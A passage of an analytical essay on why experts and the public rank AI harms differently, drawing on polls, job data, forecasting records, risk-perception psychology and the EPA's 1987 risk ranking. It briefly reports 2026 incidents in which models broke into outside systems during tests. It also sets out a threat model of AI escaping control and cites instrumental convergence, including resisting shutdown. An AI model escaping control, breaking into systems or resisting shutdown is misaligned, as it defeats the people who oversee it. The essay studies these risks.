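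Distraction could also happen in institutions, since it is harder for a ministry to fund work on two problems than for a person to worry about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments weigh against distraction in individuals, but treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented social and environmental harms less visible. British ministers made a choice of this kind when they told the AI Security Institute not to focus on bias, though there is no evidence that headlines about extinction caused it. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

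*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the critics' argument into steps, one of which is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment. The paper asks whether the talk caused the investment, and whether more investment would distract anyone from present harms. It offers the simpler account that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and faster development then made more people worry about extinction. If so, investment and worry would have risen together without the worry causing the investment.

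### What an hour of argument can change

People who attend a talk hear much more of an argument than a headline gives them. At Harvard in March 2026, Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then discussed the argument with Soares for 35 minutes and raised objections, and the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

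Of roughly 180 people present, 89 answered both times when asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but the answer options were broad bands, so this was a move of only one band. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 didn't change their answer.

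How far people moved depended on how much they already knew about the subject. (One participant had heard nothing about it and is not in the table.)

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

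If a lack of information caused the disagreement, hearing the same hour-long talk should have brought people's estimates closer together. Before the talk, familiarity with the subject had no significant relationship with people's estimates. Afterwards, those who had known less gave higher estimates than those who had known more. The audience also moved further from AI researchers, whose median answer to nearly the same question in a 2023 survey was 5%. The audience's estimates started far above that and rose towards the speaker's view.

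This is weak evidence about the public. The audience chose to attend a talk with an alarming title, there was no comparison group, and some people may have felt pressure to agree. Only two of the ten experts changed their answer. The survey also covered only one danger, so it can't show whether anyone came to rank extinction above unemployment.

A deliberative poll would be a better test. Organisers recruit a representative sample, provide balanced briefings and access to specialists with different views, and ask the same questions before and after. In 2023 Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held one on generative AI with people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. But that poll dealt mainly with how chatbots should behave, so it provides little evidence about whether participants' ranking of harms moved closer to experts'.

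A poll designed for that purpose would make people rank jobs, discrimination and weapons against each other. It would also need a group that discussed the harms without a briefing. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, stories and conversation were enough to widen the range of harms people named, so a change after a briefing might have nothing to do with the facts in it.

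### Polls before and after the incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed break-ins that put AI escaping control in the news, and by September heads of leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown. If attention drives people's rankings, worry about AI escaping control should have risen more than worry about jobs after these events.

The polls don't clearly show whether concern changed after the disclosures, because they offered different answer options. In February, before the disclosures, 63% of US adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In late September, AP-NORC found that 64% thought it was developing too fast. That looks like no change, but 16% of Pew's respondents answered "not sure", while AP-NORC's figures leave almost no room for undecided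 people. Excluding the undecided raises Pew's share to 75%, which would suggest that concern fell by about ten points.

The Quinnipiac University Poll provides a cleaner comparison. In September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March. But people may not think of an AI agent that hacks a company as part of their day-to-day lives, so their fear of catastrophe could have changed without affecting their answers.

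Other surveys found growing concern, though not specifically about loss of control. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27% of workers feared technology would make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) found that the share of Americans angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Gallup (2026) found that 39% believed AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. But the figure was 40% in 2023, so opinion can move this far without any such incidents.

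YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals worried about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Both groups lived through the same events, so the events alone can't explain the difference. Liberals and conservatives may have followed different news or trusted different politicians. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump opposed a slowdown because of competition with China.

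Even after the incidents, 52% of Americans in a Quinnipiac poll were more worried about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% were more worried about AI agents acting by themselves. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* reports that voters who had to choose between economic disruption and loss of control leaned towards economic disruption, though it may describe an earlier poll.

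Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, named job losses, including his own, as his top concern and also brought up the killer robots of the film *Terminator*. One interview can't show what other drivers think, but Theusch clearly hadn't forgotten about catastrophe. The news also didn't make AI the main issue for voters. Just before the November elections, they still put the economy and living costs well ahead of it, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

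Our World in Data notes that long-run comparable data on attitudes to AI is rare. Pew Research Center (2026) regularly asks people whether they are more concerned than excited about AI. The share who said they were was 50% in June 2025 and 52% in late June 2026, shortly before the disclosures, so Pew's next survey will allow a good before-and-after comparison. However, the question measures people's general unease about AI, not how they rank its harms.

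### What has happened to jobs

On jobs, the record so far doesn't clearly favour either the public or the experts.

Researchers often compare employment in jobs where AI can do many of the tasks with employment in jobs where it can do few. AI is a plausible cause if employment falls only in the first group, but a weak economy is more likely if it falls in both.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford University found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026) that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. According to Head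 Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026), however, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure.

A serious loss of employment in one age group can barely change the national total. Suppose, for illustration, that young people in jobs exposed to AI make up 2% of the workforce. If AI caused a 19% shortfall in their employment, total employment would be only about 0.4% lower. An economist's report of no widespread displacement and a 23-year-old's account of a terrible search for a first job could both be accurate.

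Young Americans' worries fit this pattern quite well. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that their concern is rising. Some of them may have noticed the change before it appeared in national statistics. Four years of data can't show whether the 71% of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over two decades are right, and new jobs may still replace the old ones.

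### Cyberattacks and laboratory work

The Delphi panel put weapons and cyberattacks among the most severe risks in autumn 2025. A year later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. AI may have contributed to many of these breaches.

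The experts were right about the direction. But the British agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent rather than novel, and thought that good security practice would prevent nearly all those it had seen. Many cheap attacks are much stronger evidence for a forecast of widespread moderate damage than for the panel's 21% estimate for a catastrophe by 2030.

One of the most direct tests of the biological weapons risk had a less alarming result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks.

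The trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. If it had two equal groups, and about half of each completed a given task, their success rates would have had to differ by about 16 percentage points to be statistically significant. The models it tested are also out of date. By September 2026, Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the company's risk threshold for non-novel chemical and biological weapons, according to *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*. The trial is decent evidence that mid-2025 chatbots didn't turn beginners into competent laboratory workers, but it doesn't show what a trained biologist could do with a current model.

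### Who predicted AI's progress

Experts might still deserve more trust than the public if they have been better at predicting AI. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public made the largest errors. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

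Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, they reached $100 billion by July. Todd expected faster progress than most but also guessed too low, predicting that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

These results suggest that specialists know more than other people about how fast AI improves. They give less reason to accept specialists' ranking of harms, because harm also depends on how people use AI and how well they protect themselves. AI improved faster than almost every forecast while researchers were struggling to find any fall in total employment, so someone could have predicted the progress correctly and still been badly wrong about the harm.

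One objection to experts' fears is that people with good forecasting records tend to give extreme outcomes much lower odds than specialists do. Todd's scores weaken this objection because those forecasters predicted AI's progress less accurately than the specialists did. Their low estimates of catastrophe may still be right, but their success in other fields is a less convincing reason to trust those estimates.

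### Why a quiet record settles so little

Frequent harms provide evidence quickly. If one person expects 200 data breaches a month and another expects 400, a few months of figures will usually show who is closer. With a rare catastrophe, both people expect to see nothing most of the time.

Suppose one person puts the chance of a catastrophe within five years at 21% and another puts it at 1%. An observer starts out thinking that either is equally likely to be right, and then five years pass without a catastrophe. By Bayes' rule, which updates a belief by how well it predicted the evidence, the chance that the higher estimate is right becomes

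0.79 / (0.79 + 0.99) = 0.44

Five quiet years lower the observer's confidence only from 50% to 44%. If the risk is the same every year, one quiet year lowers it to 49%. A single catastrophe would raise it to about 95%, but too late to prevent that catastrophe.

The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant. AI models are becoming more capable, so the years in which nothing happened mostly involved weaker systems than those that worry safety researchers. People who dismiss extinction as hypothetical therefore haven't shown that it is unlikely. *Big bang, low bar* makes this case against a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". As its title suggests, the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it must be for people to safely ignore it.

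That principle needs a limit, or anyone could demand attention by imagining a dreadful enough disaster. One sensible way to apply it is to look for evidence about the steps that would lead to a catastrophe. To cause one by itself, an AI system would have to escape its developer's control, do something very harmful and avoid being stopped in time. The overall probability is the product of the probabilities of these steps, each estimated assuming the earlier ones have happened. If new evidence raised the first probability from 10% to 50% and left the others unchanged, the overall risk would be five times as high, even though no catastrophe had occurred.

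The break-ins of summer 2026 are evidence about that first step, since they show that models can get into outside systems during tests. They are much weaker evidence about whether a model would go on to cause mass harm or whether people could stop it. Sceptics and worried experts could learn more from such incidents if they agreed beforehand on what would count as evidence.

### How much of the gap remains

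In Pew's 2024 survey of experts and the public, 39% of experts expected fewer jobs and 25% were highly concerned about job loss. Among the public, 64% expected fewer jobs. If the same share of experts had expected fewer jobs, and their concern had risen in proportion, a rough estimate is that 41% of them would have been highly concerned.

Different beliefs would then account for 16 points of the 31-point gap in concern. The true figure could be lower, because people who are already worried may be more inclined to predict losses. It could also be higher, because the public may have expected more jobs to disappear or less help for those who lost them.

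For attention, the largest effect that Hoes and Gilardi found was 0.28 points on the five-point scale. If people's answers had a standard deviation of about one point, an equal shift in experts' concern about jobs would raise the highly concerned share from 25% to about 35%, closing a third of the gap. However, this estimate applies a result about existential harm to jobs, and years of coverage might have a larger or smaller effect than five headlines. These ten points also overlap with the 16, since news changes what people believe as well as what they think about. Together, attention and information might explain about half of the gap on jobs, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

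Attention and information probably explain less of the disagreement about catastrophe. When experts disagree among themselves, as the Delphi panel did about misalignment, a briefing seems unlikely to bring the public into agreement with them.

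## Whether values, personal stakes and room to act explain the rest

In the 1970s, members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon rated nuclear power the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, even though they estimated that it killed the fewest Americans in an average year, about 20. Technical estimates put the deaths nearer 100, so correcting this mistake would only have made nuclear power look worse. The number of people they thought it killed in a normal year therefore doesn't explain why they rated it so risky.

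### How psychologists measure perceived risk

The League's members took part in the research that founded the psychometric approach, which uses rating scales to study what makes a hazard seem risky. *How safe is safe enough?* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) asked some participants to order 30 items by risk and others to order them by benefit. Participants gave the lowest item a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so a risk score of 20 meant twice as risky. They then judged whether each risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer the activity should be. Finally, everyone rated all 30 items on nine scales.

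Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study with 75 Americans in 2013 (*What makes risk acceptable?*, 2016). Here are the participants' average ratings for two of the items.

| What a high score means (scale of 1 to 7) | Motor vehicles | Nuclear power |
|---|---:|---:|
| People don't take the risk voluntarily | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| The harm comes later | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| The people exposed don't know the risk | 2.1 | 3.6 |
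| Science doesn't know the risk | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Skill or care can prevent death or serious injury | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| The risk is old and familiar | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| It kills many people at once | 4.1 | 6.0 |
| People dread it | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| An accident is certain to be fatal | 4.7 | 5.7 |

Many of these ratings are correlated. For example, people tend to dread hazards they consider deadly and hard to control. Factor analysis, a method that replaces many correlated ratings with a few underlying scores, reduced the nine scales to two factors. "Dread risk" covers hazards that seem catastrophic, fatal and frightening, while "unknown risk" covers those that seem new, poorly understood and slow to cause harm. Later studies, including Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), used similar scales, and their dread factor also included lack of control and unfairness, where some people bear the risk while others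 get the benefit.

### Why ignorance isn't the whole explanation

*Lesson 2 Background Notes*, a teaching handout, reprints the League members' estimates of yearly deaths. Many were far too low. The members put smoking at 6,900 deaths, against a technical estimate of 150,000, and X-rays at 90, against 2,300. But the order was roughly right. For the 25 items with technical estimates, the rank correlation between the two lists is 0.87.

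*Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2009) reports that when League members rated "risk" instead, the correlation with yearly deaths was only 0.62. For a group of experts it was 0.92. The 0.87 uses only the order of the items, so it may not be exactly comparable. League members evidently knew more about deaths than their risk ratings suggested, and were also counting something else.

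In *Rating the Risks*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein could predict the risk ratings of League of Women Voters members and students almost perfectly from dread, lethality and the number of deaths that people expected in normal and disastrous years. Experts' risk ratings had no relation to any of the nine scales for qualities such as dread and control, even though experts scored the hazards on those scales much as everyone else did. They agreed that nuclear power was involuntary, uncontrollable and dreaded, but didn't treat this as a reason to call it riskier. More facts about nuclear power wouldn't settle that disagreement, because it concerns what should count toward a risk rating.

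Beliefs still mattered, particularly beliefs about disasters. Almost 40% of respondents expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people if the next year were disastrous. The official Reactor Safety Study estimated 3,300 prompt deaths in the worst credible accident and rated such an accident extremely unlikely. Slovic and his co-authors conclude that disaster potential may explain the whole gap between nuclear power's expected deaths and its perceived risk. It explains much less about the other items, few of which could kill thousands of people at once.

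AI partly reverses the older picture, in which experts focused on deaths and the public feared rare disasters. The experts of the 1970s ranked hazards by deaths in an ordinary year, and an AI catastrophe that has never happened would score zero on that measure. The Delphi panel instead looked ahead to 2030 and gave disasters their own probabilities, while the public's longest-standing worries about AI include impersonation and misuse of personal data, which are already common.

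Dread fits some of the AI results better than others. The risk of an AI system escaping human control is new, involuntary and possibly deadly, and most Americans are concerned that AI could threaten human survival. People also lack control over smaller harms. Employees usually can't refuse a monitoring system, and illustrators whose work was included in a training set didn't volunteer it.

### Objections to the method

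Wright and colleagues point out that the well-known contrast between lay people's and experts' risk ratings rests on just 15 experts, who can't have specialised in all the hazards they rated, which ranged from mountain climbing to spray cans. The instructions also asked about the risk of dying, and the experts may have taken this more literally than lay people did. If so, checking lay people's ratings against death statistics treats a different reading of the question as an error.

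By 2009, nine studies had compared expert and lay judgements of risk, and Wright and colleagues found little evidence in them that experts were more accurate than lay people. In a separate test, life insurance underwriters and students both ranked causes of death in roughly the right order but overestimated how likely they were. The underwriters were better mainly at judging how many times more likely one cause was than another. Wright and colleagues argue that experts become accurate when their field gives them regular feedback, as weather forecasting does. Specialists in AI catastrophe get almost no such feedback.

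Another objection is that the method predicts averages much better than it predicts people. Sjöberg (2000), in *Factors in Risk Perception*, estimates that the psychometric model explains only about 20% of the variation in raw ratings. That sounds incompatible with predicting ratings "almost perfectly", but both can be true. Suppose the shared effect of qualities such as dread accounts for an amount S of the variation, and independent personal differences account for an amount P. Averaging over n people leaves S alone but shrinks P to P/n, so the share that the model explains is

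S / (S + P/n)

If S is 1 and P is 4, the model explains 20% of the variation in individual ratings and 96% of the variation in ratings averaged over 100 people.

Defenders of the method have tested how well its findings hold without averaging across people. Marris, Langford and colleagues (1997), in *Exploring the "Psychometric Paradigm"*, surveyed 131 residents of Norwich, England. Respondents disagreed about how risky a given hazard was and about its qualities, such as how well the people exposed to it understood it, but most of the links between those qualities and perceived risk still held for individuals. *Aggregate, Disaggregate, and Hybrid Analyses of Ecological Risk Perceptions* similarly reports that scores calculated from averages predicted individuals' judgements reasonably well.

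The most useful test for understanding the gap over AI comes from Santiago, Chile. In *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*, Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007) found that the psychometric model explained less when they used individual ratings, and less by about the same amount when they asked why people differed instead of why hazards differed. A disagreement between a union member and a safety researcher is a difference between people, which the model explains less well. However, *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) suggests that the classic model may be able to account for such differences too.

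Fox-Glassman and Weber's data show how an average can hide disagreement. Their ranking of the 30 risks had a correlation of 0.83 with the ranking from 1978, so the average order had barely moved in 35 years. But agreement between participants, measured by Kendall's W, was only 0.37 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical rankings). With m participants, the average rank correlation between any two of them is

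r = (mW − 1) / (m − 1)

which gives about 0.35 for the 33 people who rated risk. "The public's ranking" of AI harms may be just as stable and describe just as few people.

Studies of AI have used only parts of the method. Brauner and colleagues derived the weights on risk and benefit described earlier without asking how dreaded, voluntary or controllable each scenario seemed. The public may give risk more weight because of these qualities, but the survey didn't test this. *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk* instead examines how subjective a task is and what could happen if the AI makes an error.

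*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) groups US adults by their overall pattern of answers about AI and tests whether demographics and ideology predict which group a person belongs to. It starts from the observation that people who find one technology threatening tend to find others threatening too. Some concern about AI may therefore be a general wariness of technology, which would make a person worry more about every AI harm without changing how they rank them.

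### Culture and the make-up of the AI workforce

Psychometric studies don't explain why one person dreads what another accepts. In 1982 the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky proposed a cultural theory of risk, in which people fear whatever threatens their preferred way of organising society. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, developed cultural cognition to test the idea, as he explains in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*. Researchers place people on two scales, one from hierarchy to equality and the other from individualism to solidarity, then check whether people with different outlooks disagree about the same danger.

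The theory predicts that people accept evidence more readily when it suits their group. Someone who values free markets may doubt that an industry is dangerous, because admitting the danger would invite regulation. An egalitarian who distrusts large companies may believe the same claim too easily. If this happens with AI, people's values affect which information they accept, so values and information aren't separate explanations.

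*A Quantitative Test of the Cultural Theory of Risk Perceptions* (Marris, Langford and O'Riordan, 1998) found very low correlations between cultural outlook and perceived risk among 129 Norwich residents, only 32% of whom fitted clearly into one of the theory's four cultural types. But each outlook was associated with concern about different kinds of risk, so culture may explain how people rank risks better than how much they worry overall.

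In the United States, race and gender also seem to affect how people rate risks. Finucane and colleagues (2000) found that white men rated many hazards as less risky than women and nonwhite men did. In an earlier survey, Flynn, Slovic and Mertz (1994) traced much of this "white male effect" to roughly 30% of white men, who gave very low ratings and tended to be richer, better educated and more conservative than the rest. Their sense of control over technology, or their trust in the people who run it, is therefore a more likely cause than sex or skin colour.

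Most of the AI experts in the surveys are men, which could plausibly lower the experts' ratings. It explains much less well why some experts rank weapons above jobs, because the gender imbalance would have to lower concern about some harms more than others. Pew's figures for male and female experts suggest that this happens with bias but not with job loss.

The London survey gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. Bias was the main worry of 8% of the women and 4% of the men. Because 81% of the sample were men, that comes to about 4.8% overall. With equal numbers of men and women, the share would be 6%, which is a real change but still a minority.

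Politics may have the opposite effect. The practitioners whom Jakesch and colleagues surveyed were twice as likely as the public to lean liberal, and American liberals have become more worried than conservatives about AI ending humanity. Hiring more women might make an AI company's staff more concerned about bias, and hiring more conservatives might make them less concerned about catastrophe, but neither change would necessarily make the company's ranking of harms more accurate.

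Experts' choice of speciality probably matters more than their demographics. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts about their knowledge of safety research. Of those surveyed, 63% were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek similar means, such as resources or protection from being switched off. Scalable oversight, which refers to ways for people to supervise AI on work too difficult for them to check directly, was unfamiliar to 58%.

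Experts who knew these concepts tended to be more worried, and the study suggests that scepticism may come from not having read the research. The reverse is also possible, because people who already fear AI have more reason to read about it. Concerned participants were slightly less familiar with practical machine learning, so each side may know its own subject better. Sceptics and worriers also had some common ground, since 77% of the experts agreed that people should take catastrophic risks seriously.

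Safety researchers can be more worried than other AI researchers simply because worried people are more likely to choose safety research. Suppose a fifth of AI researchers feared catastrophe, and that they were six times as likely as their colleagues to go into safety research. Then 60% of safety researchers would fear catastrophe, even if the work had changed no one's mind. Surveying the same researchers before they specialised and again a few years later would show how much of their concern came from the work.

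### What each side stands to gain or lose

Personal stakes could affect both the public's rankings and the experts'. In Pew's survey, experts were about three times as likely as the public to expect AI to do them personally more good than harm. An engineer whose salary depends on AI products has a reason to find them safe, while a safety researcher has a reason to find them dangerous, because a larger threat can bring grants, jobs and invitations to speak. Unions want to protect their members' pay, and illustrators would earn more if companies had to license their work.

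Research on other hazards suggests that responsibility for a risk may matter more than expertise. Sjöberg argues in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* that experts generally perceive risks much as the public does, except that they judge the risks they assess and manage themselves to be drastically smaller.

They may know about safeguards that outsiders don't, or they may find it hard to admit that their own work is unsafe. Knowledge in general doesn't seem to reassure people much. Sjöberg found a correlation of only about 0.2 between knowing more about a hazard and judging it smaller, so knowledge accounts for about 4% of the variation in those judgments.

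If the same pattern holds for AI, developers should rate the dangers of their own models lower than outside specialists do. The Delphi panel is a weak test of this, because only 4% of its members worked at frontier AI companies.

An interest is a reason to check a claim, but doesn't refute it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an observer sees a 30% chance that a new system will eliminate many jobs. The union would warn about losses 90% of the time if they were coming and 80% of the time if they weren't. By Bayes' rule, the chance of losses after a warning is

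0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.33

The warning is very weak evidence, because the union would probably have given it anyway. But it still raises the probability a little, so an observer who lowers their estimate to 10% because "the union would say that" is making a mistake.

If the company selling the system would admit to job losses 20% of the time when they were coming and 2% of the time when they weren't, an admission would raise the probability of job losses from 30% to 81%. This is why disclosures such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports of their models' break-ins deserve more weight than either company's reassurances. But some admissions are less damaging to the company than they look, since a warning that a model is dangerously capable may also impress investors.

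A union or a safety researcher can avoid most of this discount by producing evidence an opponent can check. Payroll records show the same losses no matter who collects them, and a rival laboratory can repeat a test of whether a model helps with weapons. An opponent has no such way to check a bare estimate that AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, so the estimator's incentives matter more.

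Personal stakes are also a legitimate part of some rankings. When a pollster asks what worries people, a truck driver who ranks driverless trucks first for fear of being unable to pay the mortgage has answered the question. The same reasoning would distort a forecast of total harm to society. But a government that discounts everyone with a stake would lose valuable evidence, because the people with the most to lose from a system are often the first to notice its faults.

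Self-interest predicts people's answers less well than one might expect. Brauner and colleagues originally asked about each scenario's risk to society as well as to the respondent. The two ratings were so strongly correlated, among both experts and the public, that the researchers dropped the social one from the analysis. Either people saw their own risks as much the same as everyone else's or they didn't distinguish between the two questions. In the survey of US benefit claimants, people waiting for money gave speed less weight than people who weren't, although simple self-interest would suggest the opposite.

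### What each group can do about a harm

The harms each group lists also tend to be ones it has the tools to address. Unions bargain over monitoring, creators ask for copyright laws, regulators pursue what their statutes cover, and safety researchers study dangers they can test for in a model. These groups might agree about which harms are worst and still prioritize different ones.

Perceived risk and the demand for action are related but separate. In the 1978 study, participants wanted larger reductions in the risks they rated higher, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.75 in the two groups. Fox-Glassman and Weber found no significant relationship in 2013. But according to their figures, people wanted skiing to be about 12 times safer while accepting the risks of smoking as they were, which is strange enough that the result needs checking.

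The best way to tell whether a group's priorities reflect its values or its room to act is to see what it asks for once a limit no longer applies. Unions' lobbying isn't bound by the limits on bargaining, and it gives mixed evidence. The AFL-CIO's principles still leave out catastrophic harms, but SAG-AFTRA backed California's SB 1047 once the bill offered a way to act on them.

The Australians who said their government should put preventing catastrophe first also fit the tractability explanation, though the question's wording may have influenced their answers. A better test would give two random groups the same list of harms and ask one group which the government should tackle and the other which they personally worry about.

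Experts' answers are mixed on whether room to act affects their concern. The Delphi panel ranked competitive dynamics higher for severity than for concern, which might mean that experts felt unable to stop a race between companies or states. Yet the panel ranked power centralisation second for concern, although one panellist thought it would be hard to reduce. Saeri and colleagues' call for labour protections suggests that some experts would move closer to the unions' agenda if they could write laws as well as test models.

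The earlier example of three harms suggests a cleaner experiment. One party ranked them B, C, A because its budget would prevent half of B but only a twentieth of A. If a researcher told everyone that the budget would prevent the same share of each harm, that party should switch to A, C, B. A party that gave extra weight to injuries among the poor would keep its original order. A party that thought A and C unlikely would also keep its order, unless the researcher also specified how likely each harm was. Running this experiment with union members, AI developers and safety researchers, using real harms, would show how much of their disagreement comes from values and how much from what they think anyone can change.

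## How governments can weigh rankings that disagree

Governments have to spend money and write rules on AI long before anyone can say exactly why the rankings differ. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had a similar problem in the mid-1980s. It administered nine major laws, couldn't afford to meet all their goals, and served a public whose worries differed from those of its scientists. It responded by trying to rank every problem it might deal with.

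### The EPA's ranking of 31 problems

About 75 EPA managers and experts spent nine months comparing 31 environmental problems, from pesticide residues on food to abandoned waste sites, for the agency's *Unfinished Business* (1987). Four groups worked separately, each ranking the problems by one type of risk: cancer, other illnesses, damage to ecosystems, or "welfare" effects such as poor visibility (Morgenstern, 1987, *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems*). They assessed the harm that remained under existing controls and deliberately ignored how hard it would be to reduce, whether people had accepted the risk voluntarily, and whether the burden was fair.

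The agency never combined the four rankings, so it didn't have to decide how many cancer cases are as bad as one dead lake. No problem ranked high on all four lists or low on all four.

| Problem | Remaining risk, according to the experts | EPA's effort | Public concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste sites | Medium or low | High | High |
| Indoor air pollution | High for health, low otherwise | Low | Low |
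| Workers' exposure to chemicals | High for health, low otherwise | Low | Medium |
| Global warming | High for ecosystems and welfare, low for health | Low | Low |

The EPA's effort matched public opinion better than it matched the experts' ranking. Morgenstern, who ran the agency's policy analysis office, didn't think this was necessarily a mistake, since some risks were low because the agency had spent years reducing them, and they might rise again if it stopped. That defence works for industrial water pollution but not for waste sites, which ranked fairly low even though the agency had not yet done much about them. The experts were also right to be concerned about global warming, which the public then ranked near the bottom.

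The ranking depended more on judgement than its organisers had expected. For toxic air pollutants, they had reasonably good data on about 30 chemicals and little or none on hundreds, perhaps thousands, of others. They had to guess whether those 30 were the worst or only a small part of a much larger problem. Anyone who ranks the dangers of AI models that don't exist yet has to make the same kind of guess with even less data.

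In 1989 a new head of the EPA asked its Science Advisory Board to review the work. *Reducing Risk* (1990), the resulting report by a committee of 39 scientists, engineers and managers, advised the agency to focus on where it could reduce risk most, which isn't always where the risk is largest. It also advised treating ecological risk as no less important than risk to human health, a value judgment that scientific training gives no one special authority to make.

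The committee didn't attempt another full ranking. Its health group identified only four problems for which the data firmly supported a high rating, including indoor air pollution and workers' exposure to chemicals. The committee criticised the 1987 list for following existing laws and programmes and so leaving out problems such as the decline in genetic diversity. It accepted that public fears often reflect values such as justice and equity, and thought science should not be the only basis for policy.

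A year later, GAO's *Environmental Protection* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, repeated the finding that funding followed public opinion more closely than science. It partly blamed the dozen or so environmental laws, whose separate standards left the EPA little freedom to move money. It suggested that Congress consider a commission on a single environmental law, but Congress never passed one. Meanwhile, the EPA expected the yearly cost of its programme for abandoned waste sites to rise from $683 million in 1987 to more than $8 billion by 2000. The EPA's 1987 report had more effect as support for people who wanted a cost-benefit analysis of every environmental rule.

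### The case for insulated experts

Stephen Breyer, a federal judge who joined the Supreme Court in 1994, thought specialists needed more power. In a 1993 book he described a lawsuit in his own court over a toxic dump in New Hampshire. The last dispute was over $9.3 million of extra cleaning. The site was a swamp where no children played, and the soil was already clean enough for children to eat a little of it on 70 days a year. The extra work would have raised this to 245 days.

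Breyer blamed a vicious circle in which a frightening story alarms the public, Congress passes a strict law, and regulators then spend heavily to remove the last traces of a small risk while larger ones continue. He proposed a small body of risk specialists with experience in several agencies and some protection from politics. They would move resources from small problems to large ones, though elected politicians could still overrule them.

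In *The Laws of Fear*, the law professor Cass Sunstein (2001) argues that people judge a danger partly by how easily they can recall an example, so they rush to buy insurance after an earthquake and drop it as the memory fades. According to a retrospective by the Cultural Cognition Project (2016), Sunstein's later book proposes shifting power from people who rely on quick intuition to insulated agencies whose staff can reason slowly. If this is right, governments that give in to public alarm save fewer lives than they could have with the same money.

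The best-known estimate of that cost comes from Tammy Tengs and John Graham, who compared 185 life-saving measures. They calculated that the United States could save 60,200 more lives a year by moving the same money to the most cost-effective ones. Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, objects that much of this money wasn't being spent, so it couldn't be moved. The EPA had implemented only 11 of the 90 environmental measures. Tengs said that the study had treated just 20 of the 185 measures as wholly unimplemented, so it must have counted at least 59 of the 79 unused environmental measures as partly or fully in force.

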